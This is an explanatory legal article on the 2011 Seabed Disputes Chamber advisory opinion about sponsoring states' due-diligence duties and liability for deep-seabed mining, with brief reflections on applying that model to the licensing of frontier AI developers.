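# Liability of states that sponsor deep-seabed miners, and whether it could serve as a model for licensing frontier AI developers

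## How companies gain access to the international seabed, and why Nauru asked who would pay

Deep-seabed mining is the recovery of metal-bearing minerals from the floor of the open ocean, often thousands of metres down. A private company may mine the seabed beyond every country's jurisdiction only if a state sponsors it. In 2010 the organisation that runs this system asked the Seabed Disputes Chamber (the Chamber), a panel of eleven judges in Hamburg, what a sponsoring state owes if the company does damage. The Chamber answered in the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea's *Responsibilities and obligations of States with respect to activities in the Area* (2011) that the state must supervise the company diligently, and that it pays only for damage that its own failure caused. The ruling is one possible model for a government that licensed developers of frontier AI, meaning the most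 capable general-purpose models, because it would face a similar question about private companies whose mistakes could hurt people abroad.

### The Area, the Authority and the contract

The rules for mining the international seabed come from the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (the Convention). The Convention calls the seabed and subsoil beyond the limits of national jurisdiction "the Area" and declares the Area and its minerals the common heritage of mankind, a principle that dates back to a General Assembly resolution of 17 December 1970 (United Nations, 1982). Under Article 137, reprinted in IMOA's *Article 136*, no state may claim sovereignty over any part of the Area, no state or company may appropriate any of it, and all rights in its minerals belong to mankind as a whole. No national government can therefore sell a miner a concession there.

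The parties to the Convention set up the International Seabed Authority (the Authority), based in Jamaica, to act on mankind's behalf, including by signing contracts. Every state that joins the Convention automatically becomes a member. Under the Convention, the Authority's supreme organ is an Assembly in which each member has one vote. A Council of 36 elected members does the executive work and decides on applications after a Legal and Technical Commission has reviewed them.

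An approved application becomes a contract between the Authority and the miner, now called the "contractor". An exploration contract gives the contractor exclusive rights to search one stretch of seabed and test equipment there, normally for an initial fifteen years. The Authority may revise, suspend or end the contract only under conditions set by the Convention, which gives the contractor some security. In return, the Authority may inspect any installation the contractor uses in the Area, the two sides review the plan of work every five years, and the contractor hands back parts of its block on a schedule. The system covers recovering the minerals, lifting them to the surface and first separating them at sea, but not shipping them to port or extracting metal at a plant on land.

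The International Seabed Authority's *Status of contracts for exploration and related matters* (2026) lists 31 exploration contracts in force on 31 January 2026. Nineteen are for polymetallic nodules (lumps on the seabed that contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese), eight for polymetallic sulphides and four for cobalt-rich crusts. The Authority has not yet allowed anyone to mine commercially. JD Supra's *Deep sea mining in 2026* (2026) reports that the Council approved no exploitation at its March 2026 session and that the rules for exploitation remained unfinished, with liability among the unresolved parts. Forty-six countries want a moratorium or a precautionary pause, according to IISD's *Complexity and controversy dominate talks on deep seabed exploitation rules*. The 2011 liability rules have therefore never been applied to a commercial mine operating under the Authority.

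### What sponsorship adds

A company needs a sponsor as well as a contract because the Convention binds the states that have joined it, and a company, which exists under domestic law, is not a party. As the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea explained, sponsorship makes the treaty's rules effective for such a company because the sponsoring state endorses it and uses its own legal power to make it comply.

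Under the Convention, a company needs the sponsorship of the state whose nationality it holds. If another state or its nationals effectively control the company, it needs that state's sponsorship too. The company must keep its sponsorship as well as obtain it. States do not have to sponsor their own companies, and a state that chooses to do so records its decision in a certificate of sponsorship. Governments that explore on their own account hold nine of the 31 current contracts. They need no sponsor because the Convention already binds them, though at least two sent the Authority sponsorship papers anyway.

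UK Seabed Resources Ltd. kept its two nodule contracts when its parent company, Loke, went bankrupt and Glomar Minerals became its new owner, but it still had to show that a state sponsored it. The International Seabed Authority records that, when it asked about the company's situation, the company replied in part that the British government had confirmed on 28 November 2025 that it would continue as sponsor.

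A sponsored project thus has three parties. The Authority makes the rules, grants the contract and controls the work. The contractor does the work and must pay for damage caused by its own wrongful acts. The sponsoring state assists the Authority by using its own laws and officials to make the contractor obey. Nauru was worried about this last role, which the judges called subordinate.

### Nauru's question

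*Advisory Opinion of the Seabed Disputes Chamber*, a note by the legal scholar David Freestone for the American Society of International Law, describes how mining sites are allocated. An applicant proposes two broadly similar sites. The Authority gives it one and reserves the other, either for the Enterprise (the Authority's own mining arm) or for work in association with developing states. A 1994 agreement that amended the mining rules in effect shelved the Enterprise, which left developing states as the way into the reserved sites. A foreign company could then gain access if one of those states, even a very small one, agreed to sponsor it.

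On 10 April 2008 the Authority received two applications to explore reserved sites. One came from Nauru Ocean Resources Inc., sponsored by Nauru, and the other from Tonga Offshore Mining Ltd., sponsored by Tonga. Both companies had begun as subsidiaries of a Canadian firm, Nautilus Minerals. According to ASIL, Nauru had 21 square kilometres of land, fewer than 10,000 people and a gross domestic product of $34 million. Tonga had just over 100,000 people and a gross domestic product of $320 million.

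Members of the Legal and Technical Commission disagreed about what the Convention's clauses on sponsors' liability meant, and on 5 May 2009 the two companies asked the Authority to postpone considering their applications. In March 2010 Nauru proposed that the Council refer the question to the Chamber. Nauru argued, in the International Seabed Authority's *Proposal to seek an advisory opinion from the Seabed Disputes Chamber* (2010), that a state that lets a company mine on its own territory generally risks only what it already has, such as its natural environment, whereas a state that sponsors mining in the Area may owe compensation for damage far away. A poor state could therefore end up "losing more than it actually has".

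Nauru had entered the venture assuming it could shed nearly all of this risk, and it had drafted a sponsorship agreement with its company to do so. The draft is strict on paper. The company would need Nauru's approval before starting work, and approval would depend on insurance, a bank guarantee and proof of funds. Nauru's inspectors would have free access to ships and records. The company would cover any claims against Nauru that arose from the project, and Nauru could suspend the work or withdraw its sponsorship after a serious breach. But Nauru conceded that a developing state was unlikely to have the skills to verify whether a mining operation threatened serious harm. If Nauru could not monitor the work effectively, the company would hire its own supervisors, independent officers who would monitor the work on the state's behalf.

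Many of Nauru's detailed questions concerned the Convention's requirement that sponsoring states "ensure" that contractors follow the rules. Nauru objected that no legislation can ensure that a separate company always does. It asked whether "ensure" meant a guarantee and, if it meant something less, who would judge whether a state had done enough and whether a poorer state could do less than a rich one. Nauru also doubted that a lapse in supervision could ever be the actual cause of damage that the company inflicted. Its hardest question was whether a state that had met every obligation would still have to pay the remaining damages if the company had done wrong and its assets and insurance had run out.

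The International Seabed Authority's news item on the debate, *Nauru proposal gets seabed council attention*, mentions "divergent views" in the Council without attributing them. Nauru's delegate told the Council that an opinion would give sponsors more certainty and would show private investors that a working tribunal could settle disputes about the Area. The Council declined to adopt Nauru's list of questions. On 6 May 2010, without a vote or any objection, it sent the Chamber three shorter and more abstract questions. What legal responsibilities and obligations does a state have when it sponsors activities in the Area? How far is it liable if the company it sponsors breaks the rules? What measures must it take to fulfil its responsibility? The request no longer mentioned Nauru, Tonga or the draft agreement, so the answers would apply to any sponsor.

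### The opinion and its legal force

An advisory opinion is a court's answer to a legal question from a body entitled to ask one, so there are no opposing parties. Under Article 191 of the Convention, the Assembly or the Council may ask the Chamber legal questions that arise within the scope of their activities, and the Chamber must treat them as urgent. Twelve states, including China, Germany, Russia and Nauru, submitted written statements by the deadline, and nine states spoke at the hearing in September 2010. The judges refused a request from Greenpeace International and the World Wide Fund for Nature to take part, but the Tribunal put their joint statement on its website without adding it to the case file.

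The Chamber delivered the opinion on 1 February 2011. It was the Chamber's first decision, and all eleven judges agreed on it, according to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea's *Seabed Disputes Chamber Renders Unanimous Advisory Opinion in Case No. 17* (2011). The judges came from Italy, Brazil, Grenada, India, Germany, Japan, Tanzania, South Africa, China, Algeria and Russia. Dissents and separate opinions had been usual at the Tribunal, and ASIL's note calls the opinion the Tribunal's first completely unanimous ruling.

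An advisory opinion does not bind states in the way that a judgment binds the parties to a case, and the Authority's Assembly did not turn this one into a rule. Its two-sentence decision of July 2011 welcomed the Chamber's willingness to reply and took note of the opinion "with appreciation" (International Seabed Authority, 2011). The opinion still matters in practice because the Chamber also decides disputes about the Area under the same articles of the Convention. A sponsoring state that disregarded the opinion could expect the Chamber to interpret those articles the same way in a case with money at stake, especially since no judge dissented.

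Nauru went ahead, officially agreeing to sponsor the company two months after the opinion and after hearing advice only from Nautilus, according to the environmental news site Mongabay. The company's contract took effect on 22 July 2011, and Tonga's company followed in January 2012. Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026) reports that both companies were back at the Tribunal in June 2026, this time with a complaint against the Authority over an inquiry into whether they had kept to their contracts.

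### When a state answers for a company

International law does not normally treat the act of a private company as an act of the state. The Chamber took this rule from the articles on state responsibility adopted in 2001 by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of jurists. If a company from Nauru wrecks part of the seabed, Nauru is normally responsible only if it failed in a duty of its own, such as a duty to supervise the company.

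The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that a sponsoring state's duty to "ensure" compliance is a duty of conduct. The state must make proper efforts, and if it does, it has met its duty even if harm occurs. Under a duty of result, the state would be in breach whenever the required result did not come about, however hard it had tried. The ruling resolved Nauru's worry about guarantees. The judges considered it unreasonable to hold a state liable for every violation by anyone under its jurisdiction, but they also found it unsatisfactory to let the state rely on the rule that private conduct is not its own.

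The English text of the Convention is easy to misread because, in the articles on sponsorship, "responsibility" means the duty itself, while "liability" means the consequences of a breach. The judges established this by comparing the six official language versions. The Spanish text, for instance, uses a phrase that means "shall be obliged".

A state's duty can also come from a treaty, from customary international law, or from both. A treaty binds only the states that join it, while customary law grows out of general practice that states accept as law and binds them without any signature. The Chamber found that states must assess environmental impact under both the Convention and custom, so a state outside the Convention owes that duty too. The Chamber saw only a trend towards custom for the precautionary approach, which calls for action against plausible risks before the science is certain.

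### A licence for an AI developer

Under a licensing scheme for frontier AI, a developer would need a national government's permission to train or release a model above some threshold of capability. No international body issues such licences, and no treaty makes AI models the common heritage of mankind. The licensing state would therefore write the rules, grant the permission and supervise the company by itself, whereas the Authority and the sponsoring state share these tasks on the seabed. If a model trained under one country's licence shut down hospitals in another, the victims would first seek compensation from the company. If the company could not pay, or had broken no rule at home, they would ask what the licensing state owed them. The company's act would not normally count as the state's act, so the answer would depend on whether the state had a duty of its own, and on whether that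 duty came from a treaty or from custom. The states with most reason to raise this issue for AI are those that might suffer the damage, whereas Nauru raised it for the seabed as a state that might have to pay.

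## What a sponsoring state must do

The Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea described a sponsoring state's duties in its answer to Question 1 (paragraphs 72 to 163 of the opinion) and the measures that fulfil them in its answer to Question 3 (paragraphs 212 to 241). The state must supervise its contractor with due diligence. It must also do certain things itself, regardless of how the contractor behaves, which the Chamber called its direct obligations. Any scheme for AI developers built on the opinion would have to start with these duties, because a state pays for damage only if it has failed in one of them.

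### From "responsibility to ensure" to due diligence

The duty to supervise comes from three provisions of the Convention, which the Chamber cited together in paragraph 100. Article 139(1) gives states "the responsibility to ensure" that activities in the Area conform to Part XI, which governs the international seabed. Article 153(4) gives the Authority control of these activities and requires states to assist it by taking all measures necessary to secure compliance. Under article 4(4) of Annex III, a sponsoring state carries out its responsibility within its own legal system. Under the same article, it is not liable for its contractor's failures if the state has adopted laws, regulations and administrative measures that are "reasonably appropriate" for securing compliance.

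Only the annex mentions sponsors by name, but the Chamber applied all three provisions to them because a company can work in the Area only if a state party sponsors it (paragraph 101). The provisions also describe the rules that the state has to enforce in different terms, but the judges found no real difference in substance (paragraphs 105 and 106). The state has to see that the contractor obeys Part XI and its annexes, the Authority's regulations and procedures, and its own contract.

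The Chamber read the state's duty to "ensure" as a duty of conduct, which requires it "to deploy adequate means, to exercise best possible efforts, to do the utmost" (paragraph 110). Lawyers call this due diligence. The judges found support in the French and Spanish texts, whose verbs, *veiller à* and *velar*, convey diligence more clearly than "ensure" does (paragraph 114). They also pointed to article 194(2), which uses "ensure" in the same way for cross-border pollution.

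The Chamber based its definition of the duty on *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay*, a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over a river they share. In that case, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) held in April 2010 that due diligence requires a state to adopt suitable rules and also to show "a certain level of vigilance in their enforcement", for instance by monitoring public and private operators (paragraph 115). A sponsoring state with a good mining statute but no one to enforce it would therefore not meet the duty.

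The other main authority was the International Law Commission's 2001 set of articles on preventing cross-border harm from hazardous activities. Under the commentary on article 3, too, a state complies if it makes its best possible efforts to minimise the risk (paragraph 116).

The law professor Duncan French (2011), in *From the Depths*, traced the idea to the ICJ's 1949 *Corfu Channel* judgment, under which a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate other states' rights. He also noted that the Commission's articles on prevention do not strictly fit the seabed, because they cover harm in places under another state's jurisdiction or control, and the Area is under no state's jurisdiction. He did not think this undermined the Chamber's reasoning, because customary law requires the same diligence for the environment beyond national borders.

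The Chamber described the standard in two ways that seem to conflict. "Best possible efforts" and "the utmost", in paragraph 110, sound very demanding, while "reasonably appropriate" measures sound like something a competent but unambitious government could manage. Both descriptions appear in the Chamber's formal answer to Question 1. They can be reconciled if the first describes how seriously the state must take the task and the second describes the laws and inspections that result. But the judges leaned towards the milder phrase when they had to define something. In paragraph 216, they used "reasonably appropriate" to explain the stricter-sounding "necessary and appropriate" in article 139. The two sides in a liability claim would therefore quote different passages, with the state relying on the milder phrase and its opponent on paragraph 110.

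### A standard that rises with knowledge and risk

In paragraph 117 the Chamber conceded that the requirements of due diligence are hard to state precisely because the concept is variable. Measures that were once diligent enough may stop being so when scientists learn more or better technology arrives. A state that passed a sound law in 2011 and never reviewed it could therefore end up in breach.

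The standard also depends on how dangerous the work is. The judges thought that prospecting, a preliminary search for which a company needs no sponsor, is generally less risky than exploration, which is less risky than exploitation. They added that nodules, sulphides and crusts may each require a different level of diligence. A state whose contractor moves from testing equipment to commercial mining therefore has to supervise it more strictly, even if the text of the state's law has not changed. French notes the same idea in the Commission's commentary on prevention, under which a state needs to design its policies for "ultrahazardous" activities more carefully and enforce them more vigorously.

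This flexibility lets an old treaty keep up with a new industry. It would be similarly useful for AI, where a rule written for today's models could be out of date within a year. But the flexibility also makes it hard to judge compliance in advance. French considered the question inherently difficult and open to subjective judgement, though he thought the Chamber had given states a reasonably clear benchmark. The benchmark is clearest in requiring stricter supervision for riskier work (paragraph 117), but it does not specify how many inspectors a government would need.

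The Chamber's list of factors that affect what diligence requires leaves out a state's economic level. The Commission's commentary includes it, though it does not excuse poor states altogether, and French thought the Commission's approach was more balanced. The omission fits the judges' wider view that rich and poor sponsors owe the same duties unless a rule provides otherwise.

### How precaution enters the duty

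The best-known wording of the precautionary approach is Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration, which does not bind states. Under Principle 15, states are to apply the approach "according to their capabilities", and where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. David Freestone writes in a note for the American Society of International Law that the United States reportedly introduced the qualifications about cost and capabilities at the Rio conference.

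The Chamber gave two grounds for requiring sponsoring states to take a precautionary approach. First, the Authority's regulations on nodules (2000) and sulphides (2010) require these states to apply Principle 15, which makes a non-binding statement a legal obligation (paragraph 127). Second, the Chamber held that precaution is an integral part of due diligence, so a sponsoring state must take precautions even where no regulation mentions them (paragraph 131).

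The second step matters because the regulations then in force covered only prospecting and exploration for nodules and sulphides. Due diligence comes from the Convention itself and applies to every sponsored activity, including commercial mining. The step also closed a gap in the standard contracts, since the one for sulphides requires the contractor to take a precautionary approach but the older one for nodules does not mention it. The Chamber held that the sponsoring state must impose the obligation through its own law in either case (paragraphs 133 and 134).

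Paragraph 131 also sets its own test for precaution. The state must act where the scientific evidence about an activity's possible harm is insufficient but there are "plausible indications of potential risks". A state that disregards those risks has failed in its due diligence. The Chamber cited in support the Tribunal's 1999 order in the *Southern Bluefin Tuna* cases, which Australia and New Zealand brought against Japan. The Tribunal had told the parties to act with "prudence and caution" to conserve the fish, although it could not settle their scientific dispute.

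Freestone welcomed this part of the opinion and called the analysis of due diligence possibly its strongest part from the point of view of environmental law. French liked the result but had doubts about the wording. "Plausible indications" is a much lower threshold than "threats of serious or irreversible damage", and the Chamber did not explain the change. He considered two explanations and saw a problem with each. One is that precaution takes a looser form when it operates inside due diligence, but the judges treated it as the same approach in both places. The other is that the deep sea is sensitive enough to need a lower threshold, but then it is odd that the regulations simply refer to Principle 15 and that the contract clause requires precaution only "as far as reasonably possible". He concluded that the phrase was at best an unfortunate way of restating the same threshold, and at worst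 left unclear which version of precaution the Chamber saw becoming customary law.

The test's threshold is low, but the duty it triggers is fairly modest, since a state breaches it by disregarding the risk. A state that investigated a plausible danger and made the company monitor it would have a good argument that it had complied, even without banning the work. It is unclear how much more the state must do, because the same paragraph also requires "all appropriate measures" to prevent damage. A government licensing AI developers would face a similar uncertainty, since it would often have to act on evidence of danger that experts dispute.

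### The direct obligations

In paragraph 122, the Chamber lists six direct obligations, including precaution, as important examples. A state can breach one of them even if its contractor has done nothing wrong. Adequate laws protect a state from liability for its contractor's failures, but not from liability for breaching its own direct obligations.

The most general obligation is to assist the Authority in controlling activities in the Area. It adds little by itself, because the state fulfils it by exercising due diligence over its contractor (paragraph 124). The judges used it mainly to explain why a private agreement with the company is not enough and why the state must consider the interests of mankind as a whole.

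A sponsoring state must also apply best environmental practices. The Chamber went beyond the text of the 2000 nodules regulations to reach this conclusion. The phrase appears in the 2010 sulphides regulations, but the standard contract in the nodules regulations refers only to the best technology available to the contractor. The judges inferred from the newer text that the Authority's members had become convinced of the need for a higher standard, and they read the older regulations in that light (paragraphs 136 and 137). They reasoned that the law had developed and that there was no specific reason to read the older regulations differently. French admired the opinion but had reservations about this step, because the negotiators of 2000 had not agreed to the words and only ten years separated the two texts.

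The next obligation concerns emergency orders, which the Authority's Council can issue to protect the marine environment. A contractor may lack the money or equipment to obey one, so it is supposed to guarantee that it can comply promptly or that the Council will be able to take the emergency measures itself. If the contractor has not given this guarantee and the Authority's Secretary-General asks the sponsoring state to step in, the state must take measures to make the contractor provide it or to see that the Authority gets assistance (paragraph 138).

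A sponsoring state must also make prompt and adequate compensation, or other relief, available in its legal system to people harmed by pollution from companies under its jurisdiction (Article 235(2)). In practice the state needs court procedures for such claims and, where its existing law is inadequate, rules on what claimants can recover (paragraph 140). The company pays the compensation, but the state must make sure that a court has the power to hear claims against the company.

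Impact assessment is the most complicated of the six duties because it has several sources. The 1994 agreement on mining requires every applicant to submit an assessment of the likely environmental effects, and the sponsoring state must exercise due diligence to ensure that the applicant does. The Authority's regulations require the state itself to cooperate in programmes that monitor the effects of mining by comparing an "impact reference zone", which shows the effects of the work, with a "preservation reference zone" (paragraph 143). More generally, Article 206 requires a state that has reasonable grounds to expect substantial pollution, or significant and harmful changes to the marine environment, to assess the potential effects as far as practicable and report the results.

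A sponsoring state also has a customary duty to assess environmental impacts, which the Chamber took from *Pulp Mills*. In that case the ICJ was concerned with industrial projects that could harm a neighbouring country or a shared resource. The Chamber reasoned that the same logic may apply to areas beyond any state's jurisdiction and to resources that belong to mankind as a whole (paragraph 148). The ICJ also held that a state planning works likely to affect the river in that case would not have been diligent if it skipped the assessment, which makes the assessment one of the few firm minimums in an otherwise flexible standard. Customary law does not specify what an assessment must contain. For seabed mining, the detail comes from the Authority's regulations and its Legal and Technical Commission's 2002 recommendations (paragraph 149). French thought that monitoring during the work arguably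 protects the deep sea better than the first assessment does, since so little is known about the environment beforehand.

The direct obligations overlap with due diligence. The Chamber acknowledged in paragraph 123 that most of them are duties to ensure that someone follows a specific rule, and that fulfilling them counts towards due diligence. French considered this an important part of the opinion because it let the judges read into a 1982 treaty standards that states had agreed only later. He also found the Chamber less clear about how the two sets of duties relate to each other. That could matter for precaution, which is both a direct obligation and a part of due diligence. A state that ignored a plausible risk could face an argument over whether its otherwise adequate laws protected it from liability.

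### What counts as adequate measures

The "necessary and appropriate measures" of Question 3 are meant to make the contractor comply and to protect the state from liability if the contractor breaks the rules anyway (paragraph 217).

The state needs both legislation and administrative action. It needs legislation because a government cannot enforce all of a contractor's obligations through official decisions or private agreements alone, and courts in a number of countries will enforce them only if domestic law supports them. But laws alone may not be enough, so officials may also need further powers to enforce them. The Chamber suggested that the measures could include ways to actively supervise the contractor and to coordinate with the Authority so that the state and the Authority don't duplicate work (paragraph 218).

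The judges set several conditions. The measures must remain in force throughout the contractor's contract with the Authority (paragraph 219) and cover obligations that continue after exploration ends (paragraph 221). The state must keep them under review so that they meet current standards (paragraph 222), because what counts as due diligence changes over time. It must also make the contractor's obligations enforceable (paragraph 239). A law that required a company to protect the seabed but gave no official or court the power to enforce that duty would not meet this condition.

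A sponsoring state's environmental rules may be stricter than the Authority's but not more lenient, because the Convention treats the Authority's rules as the minimum (paragraphs 240 and 241). Outside environmental protection, the state has less freedom to be strict, since it may not impose conditions on a contractor that conflict with Part XI (paragraphs 231 and 232). Much of what a sponsoring state must enforce is already written down in international rules, so a court can compare the state's law with them. A country that licensed AI developers would have no such international rules to measure its law against unless governments first agreed on them.

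The Chamber also gave examples of what a national law might cover, such as a contractor's finances and technical capacity, the conditions for a certificate of sponsorship, and penalties for breaking the rules (paragraph 234). The law should make the Chamber's decisions enforceable in the same way as judgments of the country's highest court, as the Tribunal's Statute requires (paragraph 235). The judges took note of legislation in Germany and the Czech Republic as working models but did not assess either law in detail.

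These duties cover only some stages of mining. They exclude transport to land and metal processing, so Freestone warned that they leave out some of the mining activities that could threaten the environment. The Chamber did include some of the most hazardous steps, such as removing water from the minerals at sea and dumping the waste (paragraph 97). It excluded transport to land partly to avoid conflict with the law on navigation.

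### Why a contract with the company is not enough

Nauru had hoped to control its contractor and limit its own risk through a sponsorship agreement. The Chamber did not discuss Nauru's draft, but it concluded in paragraphs 223 to 226 that a state that relies only on a contract with the company has not met its obligations, however strict the contract is.

A contract with the miner is not enough, because article 4(4) of Annex III requires laws, regulations and administrative measures. The judges also gave reasons that would apply in other industries. A contract binds the state only towards the company that signed it, so a fishing fleet or a coastal country harmed by the mine could not rely on it against the state. A contract may also be secret. The Authority's rules do not require a sponsorship agreement, and where one exists, the parties need not publish it or send it to the Authority. The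 Authority receives only a certificate in which the state declares that it assumes responsibility. Without a public law, outsiders would find it difficult to check whether the state had met its obligations.

This reflected the view that a sponsoring state acts partly in the common interest of all states, by helping the Authority protect something that belongs to mankind. A private agreement with a mining company does not by itself show that the state is doing so (paragraph 226).

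French thought the judges went further here than they needed to, since the treaty's wording alone would have settled the matter. He still considered their remarks sensible and expected them to be useful elsewhere, because governments increasingly depend on private companies and a public law is more transparent than a private agreement. After the ruling, Nauru could still use a sponsorship agreement to secure an indemnity, insurance and access to ships, as long as it also had legislation and officials to enforce it.

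The Chamber did not address Nauru's plan to fall back on supervisors hired by the company. The opinion does not clearly forbid a state from using outside experts. But a state has to show its own vigilance, and it would struggle to do so if it could not understand the experts' reports or was unwilling to act on them.

### How much discretion the state keeps

The Chamber declined to give specific advice on what laws a sponsoring state should adopt, because it considered those policy choices the state's to make and such advice inconsistent with a court's role (paragraph 227). It offered only general considerations that a state "may find useful". It said that measures are reasonably appropriate only if they are "agreeable to reason and not arbitrary" (paragraph 228), and that each state must determine what this requires within its own legal system (paragraph 229).

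Paragraph 230 limits that freedom. A state must consider its options objectively, choose in a way that is reasonable and benefits mankind as a whole, and act in good faith, especially when its decision could harm mankind's interests. A state that acts unreasonably can face a challenge before the Chamber, which at least answers Nauru's question about who would judge whether a sponsor had done enough.

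French called the passage very sensible in tone but slightly abstract, and an example shows why. Suppose one government sends an inspector to its contractor's ship every year, another relies on monthly reports from the company, and a third does nothing after issuing the certificate. The third has clearly failed, but the ruling does not settle whether the second has. Paragraph 218 says only that national measures "may" include active supervision, while the passage from *Pulp Mills* in paragraph 115 treats monitoring as part of due diligence. A court would have to consider how risky the work was, what was known about it and how reliable the reports were.

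The vagueness can be defended because countries have different courts and ministries, and a detailed checklist could have limited the standard to what the judges knew in 2011, before anyone had opened a commercial mine. The judges expected the Authority to write more precise rules as the industry developed. But until it does, a cautious government cannot be sure that it has done enough, and careless governments can claim to have met the standard.

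### A contract before the law

This part of the ruling is weakest on when a state must have its laws in place. In paragraph 219 the Chamber held that a state needs laws in force throughout the contract, but that the contract can be concluded without them. The Authority can therefore sign with a company whose sponsor has no seabed mining law. The state is then in breach of its duty of due diligence from the day of signing, but the contractor still holds exclusive rights to its stretch of seabed.

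The Chamber did not explain why it did not make a law a precondition. The regulations required only a certificate of sponsorship from an applicant, and judges interpreting them could hardly add another requirement. The industry's history may also have mattered, because all but one of the contractors at the time had registered as pioneer investors under a provisional system before the Authority approved its nodules regulations. The judges accepted this order of events and required the states sponsoring those contractors to update their laws where necessary (paragraph 220).

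Another argument for the rule is that it gives a state a reason to legislate, since a state without a law loses its protection from liability if the contractor causes damage. But this works only if the government takes the risk of a large claim seriously, and that risk is lowest during exploration, when a new sponsor is most likely to have no law. Requiring a state to show its law before the Authority signs the contract would work even if the government did not fear a claim, and it would let the Authority compare the law with its own rules. The opinion does not stop the Authority's members from adding this requirement.

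Governments noticed the problem within months. In July 2011 Mexico called on the Authority to develop model laws for sponsoring states, and French records that Australia, Bangladesh and Brazil were among the supporters. Germany planned to review its own compensation laws, using the opinion as a starting point. When the Council considered the applications of the companies sponsored by Nauru and Tonga on 19 July, Germany's delegate reminded the meeting that sponsoring states should have laws in place for "active supervision" of their contractors, and the Council approved both applications.

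## When a sponsoring state must pay for damage

Under the Chamber's answer to Question 2 (paragraphs 164 to 211), a sponsoring state has to pay only if it failed to meet one of its own duties, damage occurred, and its failure caused the damage. The judges expected the Authority's members to write further liability rules for commercial mining, because it may do more damage than exploration. They offered their reading of the Convention as guidance for those rules (paragraph 168).

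### The state's failure

The main provision is Article 139(2) of the Convention. Its first sentence makes a state liable for damage caused by its failure to carry out its responsibilities. Its second sentence exempts a sponsoring state from liability for its contractor's breaches if the state took all necessary and appropriate measures to make the contractor comply. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea read both sentences as rules about the state's own conduct. It called damage by the contractor "merely a trigger mechanism" (paragraph 201), which leads to an examination of what the state did but doesn't attribute the contractor's acts to the state.

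One argument in the proceedings was that sponsoring states should face strict liability, which means paying for damage even without proof of fault. The judges rejected this in paragraph 189 because a sponsor is liable for what its contractor does only if the sponsor itself failed to exercise due diligence.

The exemption does not cover a state's direct obligations (paragraph 207). Suppose the Authority asks a state to make its contractor guarantee that it can obey an emergency order. The state ignores the request, and the contractor then cannot afford to stop a leak. The state could not defend itself by pointing to its mining law, however good. A claimant would still have to prove damage and causation, but that should be easier than in most cases, because the guarantee is meant to ensure that someone can act in an emergency.

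Article 139 is unusual because it makes a sponsoring state liable only if there is damage. The Chamber noted, citing the 1990 *Rainbow Warrior* arbitration between New Zealand and France, that under customary law a state can be responsible for breaking an obligation even if nobody suffers a material loss (paragraph 178). Custom therefore still applies when a sponsoring state neglects its duties but its contractor causes no damage (paragraph 210). Another state could demand that it end the breach, for example by passing a mining law if it lacks one, but there would be no loss to compensate.

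### Proving that the failure caused the damage

The Chamber required the damage to be linked to the state's failure as well as to the contractor. The second sentence of Article 139(2) mentions only the link to the contractor, and the Chamber took the link to the state's failure from the words "damage caused" in the first sentence (paragraph 181). It added that a court may not presume this link, so the claimant has to prove it (paragraph 182).

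Nauru had doubted that a lapse in supervision could ever actually cause damage. The Chamber's answer implies that it can, but the judges gave no test for when it does. An obvious test is what would have happened if the state had been diligent. Suppose the pipe that carries nodules up to a ship bursts. If the ministry had ignored three reports of cracks, a claimant could argue that a diligent ministry would have stopped the work. If the state had never passed a mining law, but no inspection could have found the crack, the pipe would probably have burst anyway. Under this test, the state would then owe nothing for the damage, even though failing to pass a law is more basic than ignoring reports.

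The requirement may even help the states that supervise their contractors worst. Inspections create records of what a state knew and when, which a claimant can use. Without them, the claimant has to reconstruct what an inspector would have found, and much of the remaining evidence would belong to the contractor. In July 2026 the Authority's Council urged the relevant sponsoring states to provide information on their contractors' non-compliance and on what they had done about it, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026). That information could help a claimant, but the Council only urged states to provide it.

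There is little case law on sponsors' liability. The judges had no earlier ruling of their own to rely on, and the Authority has not yet approved a commercial mine, where the potential for damage may be greater. The companies sponsored by Nauru and Tonga brought complaints in 2026, but against the Authority rather than a sponsoring state. In its interim orders of 18 July, the Chamber told the Authority to respect due process and to clarify its questions to the companies. A final ruling on those complaints might not clarify when a sponsoring state has to pay for damage.

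Causation could be even harder to prove under an AI licensing scheme that copied this rule. If a licensed model disabled a hospital network, the victims would have to show that a proper review would have found the flaw and that the state would then have refused or restricted the licence. The developer and the regulator would hold most of the test results. Experts might also disagree about whether any test available at the time could have revealed the flaw.

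### Who could claim for the Area

Neither the Convention nor the exploration regulations define which damage a state must pay for or who may claim compensation (paragraph 179). The Chamber thought the damage could include harm to the marine environment and to the Area and its minerals, which are the common heritage of mankind. It named the Authority, other miners, other users of the sea and coastal states as possible claimants.

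Some claimants could point to losses of their own, such as a miner whose nodules are buried under a neighbour's sediment or a fishing company whose catch falls. But if mining kills a community of sponges several kilometres down, no owner can sue, because nobody owns them. The Chamber considered who might claim in such a case (paragraph 180). No provision expressly gives the Authority a claim, but one may be implicit in Article 137(2), under which the Authority acts on behalf of mankind. Any party to the Convention may also be entitled to claim, because states owe the duty to protect the environment of the high seas and the Area to all other states (lawyers call such duties *erga omnes*). The Chamber supported this with article 48 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, which allows a state that has suffered no injury to invoke another state's responsibility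 for breaching such a duty.

The Chamber described both possibilities cautiously, and each has practical problems. The Authority approves the mining plans, may inspect the work, and is liable for damage from its own wrongful acts. If it sued a contractor, the contractor could reply that the Authority had contributed to the damage, and Annex III to the Convention requires a court to take that contribution into account. A state that has suffered no loss has little reason to pay for a lawsuit against another government and strain relations with it. If the state won, it is unclear who should receive the money, because the Chamber did not address this.

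A court would also have to put a value on the damage. The form of reparation depends partly on whether it is technically possible to restore what was there before (paragraph 197). If it is not, the court needs a price for an ecosystem that nobody buys or sells. The International Seabed Authority's *Draft regulations on exploitation of Mineral resources in the Area* (2026) include a proposal, which governments are still discussing, for an extra royalty based on the environmental costs of mining. Those costs would include the future value of genetic material for medicines, as well as "existence and bequest values", meaning what it is worth to people that remote species survive and that later generations inherit them. A court could borrow these methods, but it would have to apply them to what one contractor destroyed, rather than spread an estimated cost over a whole industry as a royalty does.

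An AI accident would more often harm parties that could calculate their own losses, such as a hospital or a bank, than a seabed mining accident would. Deciding who may claim would therefore matter less for AI licensing than proving causation.

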